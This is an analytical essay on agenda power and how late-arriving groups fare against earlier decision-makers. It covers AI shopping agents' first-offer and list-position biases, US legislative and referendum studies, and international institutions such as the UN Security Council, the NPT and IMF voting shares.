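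The researchers first gave the buyer's agent three identical businesses and varied only their places in the search results, to separate the effect of order from that of quality. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each place about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the business in third place 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. An unbiased agent would have chosen it a third of the time.

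The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Depending on the model and the type of business, buyers' agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13% of the time.

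Bansal and colleagues summarize this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for "response speed over quality". The figure compares how often agents accepted first and third offers, so it measures the benefit of arriving early. Showing that speed counts 10 to 30 times as much as quality would require trials that pair a fast, poor offer with a slow, good one and vary the gap between them. Improving the third offer makes no difference if the agent has paid before it arrives.

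Bansal and colleagues think the agents took the first acceptable offer rather than comparing offers. Most models also contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Customers did worse when the search returned a hundred results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They did 44% worse with GPT-5, but it ran with minimal reasoning. A longer list may lead agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, making it more likely that one of them makes the first offer.

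A market operator could remove much of the advantage by holding all offers until a fixed time and showing them together. The remaining advantage would come from an offer's place on the list, an effect that several studies from 2026 measure on newer models.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels in 3,600 tasks and repeated each task with the hotels in the opposite order. Five models took the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though some other small models did better. The choices of the remaining 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, depended enough on the offers for Kireyev to estimate their preferences, but some still leaned toward one position.

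*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that an AI shopper picked the first product listed in 56% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of trials where the other cues were weak. The study also expresses the advantage of being listed first as a price difference, which depends on how sensitive the model is to price. A seller further down the list can therefore make up for its position with a discount if the buyer's model is price-sensitive.

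The direction of the effect can differ between models. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between two neutrally described software tools. OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the one listed first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in only 21%. For one small OpenAI model, heavy praise in the second listing outweighed its position.

The order of offers also matters when AI agents bargain, where the other side can respond. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models negotiated the price of a camera. Final prices were generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and the average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. People show the same tendency to stay close to the first number they hear, which is known as anchoring.

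But AI models don't always favour whatever comes first. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from two people with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller, and ran every case in both orders. Of the responses that took a side, 52.5% favoured the person who came first. Reversing the order moved the average response by about 0.1 on a scale from −2 to 2. If this result holds more widely, a group trying to influence a shared AI system would gain little by getting its instructions in first.

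### People hold back, AI buyers stop early

The human and AI experiments depart from theory in opposite directions. Human proposers usually get less than the models predict, because people haggle, retaliate and care about fairness. In Magentic Marketplace, the first seller gets far more than theory suggests, since a buyer who loses nothing by waiting has no reason to prefer the first of several equal offers.

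If AI agents negotiate for both sides in a fast transition, some of the social pressure that restrains human agenda setters may disappear. An agent that accepts the first adequate proposal doesn't punish a greedy proposer, and a late group that relies on such agents could lose decisions it had the means to contest. But the experiments with people and with AI agents used tasks too different to show that AI agents would do worse than people at the same negotiation. A direct comparison would require running Baron and Ferejohn's game with both.

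An advantage that depends on the habits of one AI model may also be short-lived. A buyer can switch models or change the instructions, and a seller who benefited from being listed first might then do better listed second. The proposer's advantage in the experiments with people looks more durable, because it depends on a rule and on partners who gain from keeping that rule.

In some of these experiments, extra votes brought less than a proportional share, while a discount or better advertising could offset a poor position on a list. A late group should therefore recover more easily from a bad position in a market, where it can improve its offer, than from a committee rule that keeps its offer from reaching a vote.

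### Testing what happens after a late group catches up

None of these experiments includes a group that starts poor, loses an early decision, grows as rich as its rival and then tries to undo the decision. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), six AI models competed for users for 100 steps before a seventh joined. When the newcomer was Qwen3, a strong model, and the market was only lightly concentrated, the middle- and lower-ranked models ended up with almost indistinguishable market shares. This suggests that a good product can win users late in such a market, but the six earlier models had no power to write the market's rules, so the newcomer had no early rule to overturn.

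A suitable experiment could have two groups share an income of 100 tokens a round for ten rounds. Nine other participants would vote on how to divide it and could accept payments from either group. At the start, the early group would have three times as much money as the late group and the sole right to propose, and the default would be an equal split. After the fourth round, in half of the sessions, the experimenter would give the late group enough money to match the early group. The right to propose would also pass to the late group in half of the sessions, chosen independently. Comparing the four combinations would show how much the late group gains from money alone and from the right to propose alone, and whether it needs both.

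The results should subtract what the late group spends to influence decisions. Suppose it receives 20 tokens a round under the early group's rule, and 50 in comparison sessions where the groups are equal from the beginning. If it receives 44 once resources are equalized but pays 12 a round for votes, it keeps 32, so it has recovered 12 of the 30 tokens it was losing, or 40%. If the late group regularly recovered most of the loss with money alone, while the early group still controlled the proposals, that would be strong evidence against the claim that equal resources are not enough.

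Further sessions could test ways for the late group to undo or offset the early decision. The experimenter could keep the decision closed until the eighth round, enforce promises of compensation in only some sessions, or let the late group pay to leave and set up a smaller pool. AI agents could play thousands of these games cheaply, but the experimenter would have to deliver the two groups' messages at the same moment and vary which appeared first. Otherwise a tendency to favor whichever came first, like the one in Magentic Marketplace, could decide the vote regardless of wealth.

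## Evidence from legislatures and referendums

Legislatures and referendums settle questions that people fight over for years, whereas laboratory committees divide small sums and then disband. Some of the legislative and referendum records go back more than a century. Researchers have used them to test whether control of the agenda changes outcomes, and whether a decision still makes a difference decades later, after its opponents have had plenty of time to organize.

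### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts worked much like the setter model. School officials were the setter, and the state constitution fixed the default budget, which in many districts was too low to run the schools. Voters usually approved a budget in time to keep schools open, but some districts closed their schools for several months.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analyzed 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a default of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with defaults just below that amount proposed budgets about 14% higher than those with defaults just above it, after allowing for differences in income, the cost of school taxes and the number of students per family.

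Above the line, districts with higher defaults proposed slightly more, although the simplest version of the model predicts that they would propose less. The theory can fit this result if officials don't know who will turn out to vote. The result still suggests that the threat of closure was what worked in Oregon, and that officials had much less to bargain with when the default only meant a tighter budget.

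Voters also behaved as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, didn't exist. Ladha and colleagues estimate that each dollar of aid therefore added a dollar to spending and didn't reduce local taxes. Overlooking the aid also made the default look worse than it was. With the aid included, nearly every district was above the $211 line, so many voters may have feared a closure that wouldn't have happened. A group that became rich late could pay for leaflets to correct this kind of mistake.

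State law let officials hold several votes a year, so they could try again after a rejection. Of the 111 districts, 42 needed more than one vote, and all of them had passed a budget by the fourth. Officials hardly lowered their requests between votes. After the first defeat, 16 districts proposed the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suspect that more supporters turned out as closure came nearer. They mention a Michigan district where an identical budget passed on the second vote, when more women with school-age children took part.

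Oregon's officials could try again after a defeat and needed to win only once, so opponents had to win every vote. The setter in Diermeier and Fong's model can also replace a deal that has passed, which Oregon's officials could not do.

Comparing districts at a single point in time can mislead, because places with low defaults may have been unusual in other ways. Oregon later provided a better test by changing the default. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed every district at least its previous year's spending if voters rejected the new budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets, even though they still made all the proposals. A late group that can't take over the right to propose may therefore gain a lot from changing what happens when a proposal fails, though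 it still needs somebody to put that change to a vote.

Some setters use their position more than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like the budget-maximizing setter of the theory, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon from 1981 to 1986, also reports that large districts used low defaults and implied threats of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. But it finds that these districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, the opposite of what Ladha and colleagues found for 1971. The evidence that the default matters is more consistent than the evidence about what voters know.

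### Committee chairs and their donors

Joining the US Senate's Appropriations Committee, which divides up federal spending, didn't make senators any better at securing federal money. Between 2007 and 2010, senators on the committee secured twice as much money as other senators through earmarks, which direct spending to particular local projects. But Berry and Fowler, in *The power of committee chairs*, point out that senators who were about to join were already getting just as much. Members got more than other senators because the committee attracted people who were already good at securing money.

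Berry and Fowler therefore compared the same members of Congress before and after they changed positions, across virtually every committee and almost all federal spending. They found that an ordinary committee seat made little difference to how much federal money a member's constituents received. Even a seat on the Agriculture Committee didn't bring them more agricultural spending. But members who became chairs of Appropriations subcommittees got much more for their constituents from the programmes their subcommittee oversaw.

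A second study by Berry and Fowler, *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* (2018), measured how far members' own bills got, how much donors gave them, and how much lobbyists who had once worked for them could charge. Ordinary committee seats again had small effects and chairmanships had large ones. Members' success with their bills was fairly flat before they became chair, jumped when they took over, and stayed high while they kept the post.

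Committee chairs have one vote, like other members, but they also schedule or block hearings, refer bills to subcommittees, and hire, fire and direct most of the staff. Comparing chairs with ordinary members is therefore close to a test of agenda power, although it can't separate the effects of controlling the calendar from those of controlling the staff.

That distinction matters to a late group because expertise is easier to buy than a chairmanship. For *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress*, Curry interviewed congressional staff and collected every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008. He concluded that committees can shape legislation through specialized knowledge even when the traditional procedures that favored them have broken down. If he is right, a late group with enough money could gain influence by hiring people who know as much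 as the committee does. Berry and Fowler's results suggest that this wouldn't be enough, since ordinary members also learn about their committee's subject but seem to gain little influence from it.

Businesses appear to think influence over the agenda is worth paying for. Most research finds that campaign donations have little effect on how legislators vote, so it is puzzling that companies give so much. In *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, Fouirnaies (2017) proposes that companies are trying to influence which bills leaders move forward before the vote. He used more than 45,000 records from the 99 US state legislative chambers, each covering one legislator in one session between 1988 and 2012, to measure how donations changed when a legislator became a leader or a chair, relative to the trend for colleagues who hadn't.

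The average legislator received 1.34% of the money that industry gave to members of the chamber. Becoming a party leader added 0.87 percentage points to a legislator's share, and becoming Speaker or presiding officer added 1.75. Chairing a committee generally added only 0.17 points, but chairs of committees with important procedural powers, such as Rules, gained far more. When a legislator became chair of the committee that oversaw a sector, their share of that sector's donations rose by 0.94 points.

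Speakers with more formal powers attracted more money. Fouirnaies warns that this is only a correlation, since states that give their Speakers extensive powers may differ in other ways. The estimated effect of being a party leader on donations almost tripled between the late 1990s and the early 2010s.

This evidence suggests that donors can seek access to the agenda through a committee chair as long as the chair's office is open to them. Each new chair gives groups that arrive late another chance to compete, although the best-informed donors give first. Berry and Fowler found that contributions often rose just before a member became chair.

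Fouirnaies could observe how much donors gave, but not what they got in return. The same donation might easily buy more for a donor who wants to keep the existing rule, and so needs the chair only to do nothing, than for one who wants to change it. Donations to keep a rule would also leave little trace if they worked, for the reason Bachrach and Baratz gave about issues that never come up.

### A lottery for the right to propose

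Ambitious and capable people tend to become chairs, and researchers can never be sure they have fully controlled for this. Canada's House of Commons, however, assigns a small amount of agenda power at random. Since 2004, it has drawn the names of all members who aren't ministers or parliamentary secretaries, and they may introduce a bill or motion in the order of the draw until the parliament ends.

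In *A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success*, Loewen, Koop and colleagues (2014) used the first two parliaments under this system to test whether the right to propose helped members at the next election. Members of the governing party who won the right gained 2.73 percentage points more of the vote than those who didn't, while opposition members gained nothing. The governing members' gain was surprising because Canadians mostly vote for parties and pay little attention to what individual members do.

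The effect did not hold when Green and Sevi (2022), in *The effects of proposal power on incumbents' vote share*, added four more parliaments, for a total of 1,266 members who stood again. The estimated gain for members of the governing party fell to 0.06 points. For all members together it was 0.6 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The original finding seems to have been due to chance in a small sample.

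Votes are an odd way to measure the value of agenda power. The lottery had a far larger effect on proposals than on votes. Of the 599 members whose names were drawn early enough to make a proposal, 573 made one, and none of the other 667 members did. Parliament adopted 63% of proposals from the governing party's members and 23% of those from the opposition.

The lottery assigned turns at random but not party membership, and opposition members may have proposed bolder measures, so the gap between 63% and 23% isn't an experimental result. Some members who lost the draw may also have persuaded a winner to propose their idea. Still, the figures fit the view that a right to propose is much more valuable to someone who already has allies in the majority. They also show that a minority with a guaranteed turn can sometimes get its way. Money can't improve a member's place in the draw, so a lottery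 is an interesting rule for anyone who worries that early or wealthy groups will control the agenda.

The number of members who get a turn depends heavily on how long the parliament lasts. In Green and Sevi's data, 150 of 181 members could make a proposal in the 2011–2015 parliament, but only 56 of 229 could in the 2019–2021 parliament. Canadian prime ministers have considerable freedom to call early elections, so they have some timing power over an agenda whose order they can't choose.

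### Waiting for a window

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the best-known account of how issues get onto an agenda, is based on 247 interviews that the political scientist John Kingdon and his assistants conducted in the late 1970s. They asked officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers working on US health and transport policy which issues were getting serious attention and why.

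Kingdon concluded that specialists usually work out their proposals long before anybody in power wants them. Public problems come and go, and elections change the political mood, more or less independently. A policy window opens when a pressing problem and a favourable political moment coincide with a ready proposal, and the window may close within months. Supporters of urban mass transit, for example, promoted it as an answer to traffic congestion, then to pollution, and later to energy shortages.

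This is fairly hopeful for a late group. A crisis unrelated to the original dispute can reopen an old decision, and a group with money can keep a draft and staff ready until then. The early group can do the same, and may be better placed to know when the decision is about to be reopened.

However, the interviews are weak evidence about cause. People who have just won tend to remember recognizing and seizing an opportunity. If observers identify a window mainly because something passed, the theory is almost impossible to disprove. Kingdon also examined cases in which nothing happened, but he could not compare similar proposals that differed only in whether a window was open. His account is more useful for understanding how Washington worked than for estimating how much an open window helps a proposal.

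### Policies that barely pass

To find out whether decisions last, researchers need to know what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way. Comparing all winners with all losers doesn't help much, because a measure that gets 70% of the vote is more popular than one that gets 30% and would probably do better later regardless of the first vote.

A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff. A measure that gets 50.2% of the vote is much like one that gets 49.8%, and bad weather in one county could have changed either result, but only the first becomes law. If measures that barely passed and measures that barely failed differ greatly twenty years later, the vote itself is the likely cause.

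The "regression" part adjusts for the small differences that remain. Suppose that after twenty years, policies that got 52% of the vote are in force 84% of the time, and those that got 51% are in force 82% of the time. A line through those two points reaches 80% at the 50% cutoff. Suppose also that policies that got 49% are in force 28% of the time, and those that got 48% are in force 26% of the time. A line through those points reaches 30% at the cutoff. The estimated effect of passing is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff, which is 50 percentage points.

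The economist Zach Freitas-Groff applied this method to more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in referendums since 1900, all of which passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) reports that just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. According to the abstract of the full paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force after 20, 40 and 100 years.

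Many of the defeated measures that eventually passed did so within the first years or decades, and after that the share of policies in force changed little. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of passing a measure halves in about fifty years, but about 40% of it remained after a century, compared with the quarter that would have been left at a constant rate of decline. He thinks that passing a measure adds at least a hundred years, on average, to the time the policy is in force. Only votes from the early twentieth century are old enough to measure the effect after a hundred years, so the figures for the longest periods depend on fewer and older cases.

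People who narrowly failed to pass a policy eventually had it almost 40% of the time, while people who narrowly failed to stop one were eventually rid of it only slightly more than 20% of the time. It therefore seems easier to get a policy adopted after a defeat than to remove one that has passed. Part of the difference may reflect a long period in which states adopted more and more policies of every kind.

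Old laws do not seem to survive just because they are too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. Freitas-Groff rated each measure's importance and used official forecasts of its cost, and neither made a difference to how long the effect lasted. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger. The effect was similar across subjects and for measures from the left and the right. He found much the same pattern in state laws, acts of Congress and referendums in other countries, though for some of these he had fewer measures and could follow them for less time.

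Close votes might still be a special case. In a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff simulated the effect for more popular measures. For those with more than 55% support, losing a vote still mattered a great deal after a century, but the effect was about a quarter smaller because a popular proposal that fails is more likely to pass on a later attempt.

### Why nobody goes back

Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that attention fades. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then tends to return to normal whichever side won, and most voters and potential campaign organizers stop thinking about the question. He found no sign that voters changed their minds after living with a policy or that policies gradually built up their own supporters.

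Freitas-Groff's findings are less discouraging for late groups than the hundred-year figures make them look. If the main obstacle to changing old decisions is inattention, a late group needs a campaign, which money can buy. It would have to compensate everyone who had adapted to the old rule if decisions lasted mainly because of increasing returns.

These findings don't prove that a campaign would usually succeed. Policies that were likely to attract more interest after the vote did persist less, but the difference was modest. State referendums also cover relatively few decisions like a twenty-year grid connection, where construction starts as soon as the builders have permission. Fading attention may explain the persistence of a tax rule or a ban much better than that of a physical network.

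Decisions also seem easier to reverse partly than fully. Freitas-Groff found suggestive evidence that tax measures persist less, and that bills which fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. People can compromise over the size of a tax, but they have less to negotiate when a state must either have a policy or not. In the grid example, a late group would probably find it easier to get a lower connection fee or a tenth of the capacity than to get the council to cancel the old connections.

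The gap of about 40 points already includes the effect of everything the losing side did later. Freitas-Groff estimates that it would have been around 60 points if the losers had never tried again. This assumes that a second vote has the same lasting effect as a first, which he calls a fairly strong assumption. If it is roughly right, later attempts closed about a third of the gap that a defeat would otherwise have left. He concludes that the people who propose policies have most of the control, because a small number of them decide whether anyone raises a question again.

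### People who stay in office

Elections seem much better for latecomers than referendums, because the question comes up again on a fixed date without anyone having to raise it. Fowler and Hall (2015), in *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results*, used close races to see how long one result matters. Their data cover elections to Congress from 1946 to 2010 and to state legislatures from 1972 to 2010.

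In the US House, a Republican who barely won was 39 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote than a Democrat who barely won would have been in the same district. The party that won such a race was still more likely than not to hold the seat ten years later, and in the Senate and the lower chambers of state legislatures, even thirty years later. The effect on how the district's representative voted lasted more than a decade in every type of chamber and more than two decades in some.

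Some critics doubt that the outcomes of close elections are effectively random, because incumbents won very close House races more often than chance would predict for much of the twentieth century. A candidate with a good organization may be able to secure the last few hundred votes needed to win. Fowler and Hall tested for this in several ways, including leaving out the closest races, and their results held up. Other researchers haven't found this pattern in the Senate or in state legislatures.

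Legislators didn't move toward the views of their district over time, and voters didn't systematically punish them for failing to do so. Even districts that leaned heavily toward one party tended to keep a representative from the other party for several terms after a narrow win, although the losing party had more supporters from the start.

Fowler and Hall attribute most of the effect to individual politicians who keep running for re-election. Other research has found that incumbents attract more donations and scare off strong challengers, so an early win can also delay the point when the other side reaches parity. The effect was larger when the original race was for an open seat, probably because new candidates are younger and stay longer, and smaller in states with term limits. A term limit opens the seat on a date the incumbent can't postpone, which is much more useful to a latecomer than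 a right to compete against the incumbent.

### Towns that vote again

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) conclude in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* that voters often reverse an initial defeat. They studied American towns, which often hold referendums on whether to spend money on protecting open land from development, and compared towns where such a measure barely failed with towns where it barely passed. For every hundred towns in each group, those where the measure failed later held about 50 more referendums than those where it passed, and approved about 28 more.

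These numbers are close to Freitas-Groff's, although the two results sound like opposites. The hundred towns that won began with a lead of a hundred successful measures, and the towns that lost reduced that lead by 28. Freitas-Groff found that somewhat under 40% of narrowly defeated policies were eventually in force, over a much longer period and across all sorts of policies. In both cases, narrow losers make up substantial ground, but most of the early winners' advantage survives.

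Land conservation is also a favorable case for advocates seeking a second vote. According to the Lincoln Institute's *Conservation Through the Ballot Box*, nearly 80% of about 1,550 conservation measures passed between 1998 and 2006. Dividing one of Gill and colleagues' two estimates by the other suggests that a little over half of the extra attempts succeeded, so advocates who had just lost seem to have had a harder time than advocates in general. They revised their proposals without a consistent strategy, but voters appear to have responded well to the changes they made. Oregon's school officials, who could threaten to close the schools, had succeeded with almost no changes to their proposals.

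None of these researchers followed a losing side that later became as rich as the winners. The narrow losers in Freitas-Groff's data started with nearly equal support, getting at least 47.5% of the vote where a simple majority decided, but more than half of them still didn't have their policy a century later. Nearly equal support at the time of a decision therefore doesn't guarantee an equal say in the eventual outcome. However, the comparisons don't show which side had more money, either at the time or afterwards.

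The missing information could make reversal look more or less likely. Many of the losing campaigns probably ran out of money or broke up, so a well-funded challenger might have overturned more of the old decisions. But the people who lost could start again the next year, while people were still interested in the issue. A group that reaches parity after twenty years has missed the period when many of the recorded reversals happened, and it first has to revive that interest.

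Delay can also change the value of a reversal. Gill and colleagues count referendums, so a town that votes to protect land on its second attempt counts as a success. By then a builder may have bought the field that the first campaign was meant to save, and the town would then have to spend the money on a different one.

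## Historical cases of groups that caught up after the rules were written

Several governments have gained the resources they lacked when others wrote the rules, and the record shows what each of them then tried.

### Permanent seats on the Security Council

The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave permanent seats on the Security Council to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Each can veto any non-procedural decision. Germany and Japan had just lost the war, and India signed the Charter while still under British rule.

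The UN divides its regular budget largely by national income, so the shares are a rough guide to who has caught up. Under the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), Japan pays 6.93% for 2025–27 and Germany 5.69%. Britain pays 3.99%, France 3.86% and Russia, which took over the Soviet seat, 2.09%. India's 1.11% share understates the size of its economy, which is larger than France's or Russia's, because the formula gives a large discount to countries with low income per person.

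Japan overtook the Soviet Union as a contributor to the UN budget in 1986, according to The Japan Times (2024). By 2000 it was paying about a fifth of the budget, more than Britain, France, Russia and China combined. If greater resources were enough to reopen the decision about who holds permanent seats on the Security Council, Japan should have had one by then. It did not get a seat when its bargaining position was strongest, and its share of the budget has since fallen by two thirds.

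Article 108 of the UN Charter (*Chapter XVIII*) requires two thirds of the General Assembly to vote for an amendment and two thirds of all members to ratify it, including every permanent member of the Security Council. With 193 members, that means 129 countries, and any one of the five permanent members can block an amendment that the other 192 countries support.

The members have enlarged the Council once under this rule. By 1963 decolonization had more than doubled the UN's membership, and that year the Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats from six to ten. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified the change within two years. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* records that the votes needed for a Council decision rose from seven to nine at the same time. The new members, most of them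 poor, held a majority in the Assembly, but the change they asked for left every veto in place.

Germany, Japan, India and Brazil, known as the G4, made their most serious attempt to gain permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 2005. They drafted a resolution to add six permanent seats but never brought it to a vote, because they couldn't agree on a joint text with the African states whose support they needed. Italy and Pakistan, which didn't want Germany and India promoted above them, campaigned against new permanent seats, and China opposed Japan's bid. The proposal failed before any permanent member had to refuse ratification.

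India still has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council. IANS's *India rejects proposal to expand only non-permanent UNSC membership* (2026) reports that in June 2026 India called adding only elected seats "bordering on failure". In July the General Assembly carried the negotiations over to its next session, which IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) describes as an annual ritual. IANS's *G4 ministers express 'strong concern' over failure of UNSC reforms process* (2026) reports that in September the ministers called the talks "largely ineffective" after 18 years and were still asking for negotiations on an actual text to begin. This looks more like what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making than like a lost vote.

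The World Federalist Movement's *Reviving Article 109* recommends another procedure, a conference to review the Charter. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. All five permanent members would still need to ratify any amendment the conference recommended. The G4 could use the conference to get a proposal onto the agenda, which would at least force the permanent members to refuse it openly.

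### A cut-off date for nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries met this condition. The cutoff had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened, so no other country could qualify by rushing to test a device. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the negotiations in Geneva and submitted identical drafts.

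India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. It exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, a little over seven years after the treaty's cutoff for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, and tested weapons again in 1998. Outside estimates for early 2025 put its arsenal at about 180 warheads and Britain's at about 225, so India has come close to matching one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

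To change the date, a majority of the treaty's members would have to agree, including all five recognized nuclear states and every member on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. That decision gave them a chance to bargain over its terms. In 1995 they won a stronger review process, but they extended the treaty indefinitely and so gave up the next such chance. India had no vote because it was not a member.

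India's first test also prompted a group of exporting countries to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear material and equipment. These restrictions were the main practical disadvantage for India of being outside the treaty. In September 2008, after heavy lobbying by the United States, the group exempted India from its ban on selling to countries that don't put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. In return, India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and to keep to its moratorium on tests. India regained most of the trade without being recognized as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The group decides by consensus, and China has been among the members opposing India's 2016 application to join.

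Wealth probably helped India get its exemption. Suppliers wanted its reactor contracts, and the United States wanted it as a partner against China. Pakistan has nearly as many warheads as India but a much smaller economy, and it has no exemption. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Pakistan's leading nuclear scientist had sold weapons technology abroad.

In return, the countries that did sign as non-nuclear states received a promise that the five nuclear states would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline and no penalty for failing to do so. More than half a century later, all five still have their weapons, which is roughly what one would expect given the commitment problem.

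### China's votes at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries struggling to pay their foreign bills. Each member's quota determines what it contributes and most of its votes. The United States and European countries led the design of the system at the end of the Second World War.

The IMF's original agreement, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required four fifths of the votes to change any quota. Members later raised the threshold to 85%, which also applies to amendments (IMF 2016). The United States now has about 16.5% of the votes, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. Its share has become too small to block a quota change alone under the original rule, but the higher threshold let it keep its veto.

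China's economy grew from 3.6% of world output in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Its share of IMF votes is 6.08%, slightly less than Japan's, although Japan's economy is less than a quarter the size of China's. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques write in *A Challenging Imperative* that applying the IMF's quota formula to every member would more than double China's share, to 13.84%. The United States would drop to 13.99% and lose its veto, which they call a non-starter in negotiations.

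The members normally apply the formula only to newly created quotas, which would have been much easier for the United States to accept. In December 2023, the governors approved a 50% increase in total quotas, with 92.86% of the votes in favour (IMF, 2023). If they had distributed the increase by formula, China would have ended up with roughly 8.7% of the votes and the United States with 15.7%, still enough to block. (This treats vote shares and quota shares as equal, which is nearly right.) On the same arithmetic, a third such increase would push the United States below 15%, so it had some reason to resist the precedent. The members instead raised every quota in proportion. Shalal reports that this largely followed a US-backed plan to postpone larger shares for China, India and Brazil.

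China had gained from an earlier round in 2010, when the governors agreed on reforms that would put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the ten largest members. The reforms needed the consent of the United States, which under US law was up to Congress. By April 2015, most members had approved the reforms but the United States had not, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). Congress approved them that December, and by the following month 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted, as the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* shows. China's economy had kept growing during the five-year wait, so the new shares were out of date when they took effect.

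*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Treasury was still seeking congressional approval even for the 2023 increase, which takes nothing from the United States. The governors had asked for proposals for a new quota formula by June 2025, but by April 2026 the members had agreed only on principles for future talks. Under these principles, published by the IMF (2026), shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy while "avoiding excessive change" in any single review. With that limit on change, a country whose voting share is a third of its economic weight could wait through several reviews, which normally come every five years.

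China received some compensation in 2011, when the IMF created an extra post of deputy managing director, which a Chinese citizen has held by custom since then. China has committed about $63 billion to the IMF on top of its quota, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this has no effect on China's voting share. The IMF can use China's wealth while the United States keeps its veto. China could end this arrangement only by withholding money from an institution it also wants to influence.

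### A bank that China could start itself

Latecomers face a further obstacle at the World Bank, which finances development projects. Vestergaard and Wade explain that every shareholder has a right to keep its existing share when the bank raises new capital, so any of them can refuse to let its votes shrink. China had reason to ask for more votes as its economy grew, but that growth didn't give the other shareholders a reason to agree.

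China proposed its own development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, in 2013. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and a planned capital of $100 billion, of which China subscribed about $30 billion. American officials had raised concerns about how the bank would be run, and the United States and Japan stayed out, but Britain, Germany and France joined. China has 26.4% of the votes, and the most important decisions need three quarters of the votes, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

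This is the clearest case here in which wealth made the difference. China needed nobody else's permission and had the money to make joining attractive. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's frustration over its voting share elsewhere is widely credited as one of its motives.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank gave China only part of what it lacked. The bank finances roads and power lines but doesn't rescue countries in a currency crisis, so China's small share of the IMF's votes still matters. Canada, which joined later, suspended its participation indefinitely after the bank's communications director resigned in 2023, alleging that the Communist Party dominated the bank. A founder with a veto has to persuade other members that it won't abuse its position, and this is harder for a late group if those members can still use the old institution.

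The new bank may also have helped reopen the old decision. Congress approved the 2010 IMF reforms one month before the Chinese-led bank opened, and supporters of the reforms had argued that American delay was driving China to build alternatives. But Congress passed them in a large spending bill that involved many other bargains, so the timing is only weak evidence that the bank influenced the vote.

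### A change of government in China's UN seat

The Republic of China first held the permanent seat that the Charter gave to China. In 1949 its government lost the civil war and withdrew to Taiwan, while the Communist Party proclaimed the People's Republic in Beijing. The government in Taipei kept the seat for another 22 years.

The Republic of China kept China's UN seat partly through control of the agenda. Every year from 1951 to 1960, at American urging, the General Assembly voted not to consider who should represent China. When that became hard to sustain, the United States and its allies persuaded the Assembly in 1961 to declare Chinese representation an "important question", which under the Charter requires two thirds of the votes. In 1970, a resolution to seat Beijing won by 51 votes to 49 but failed because it fell short of two thirds.

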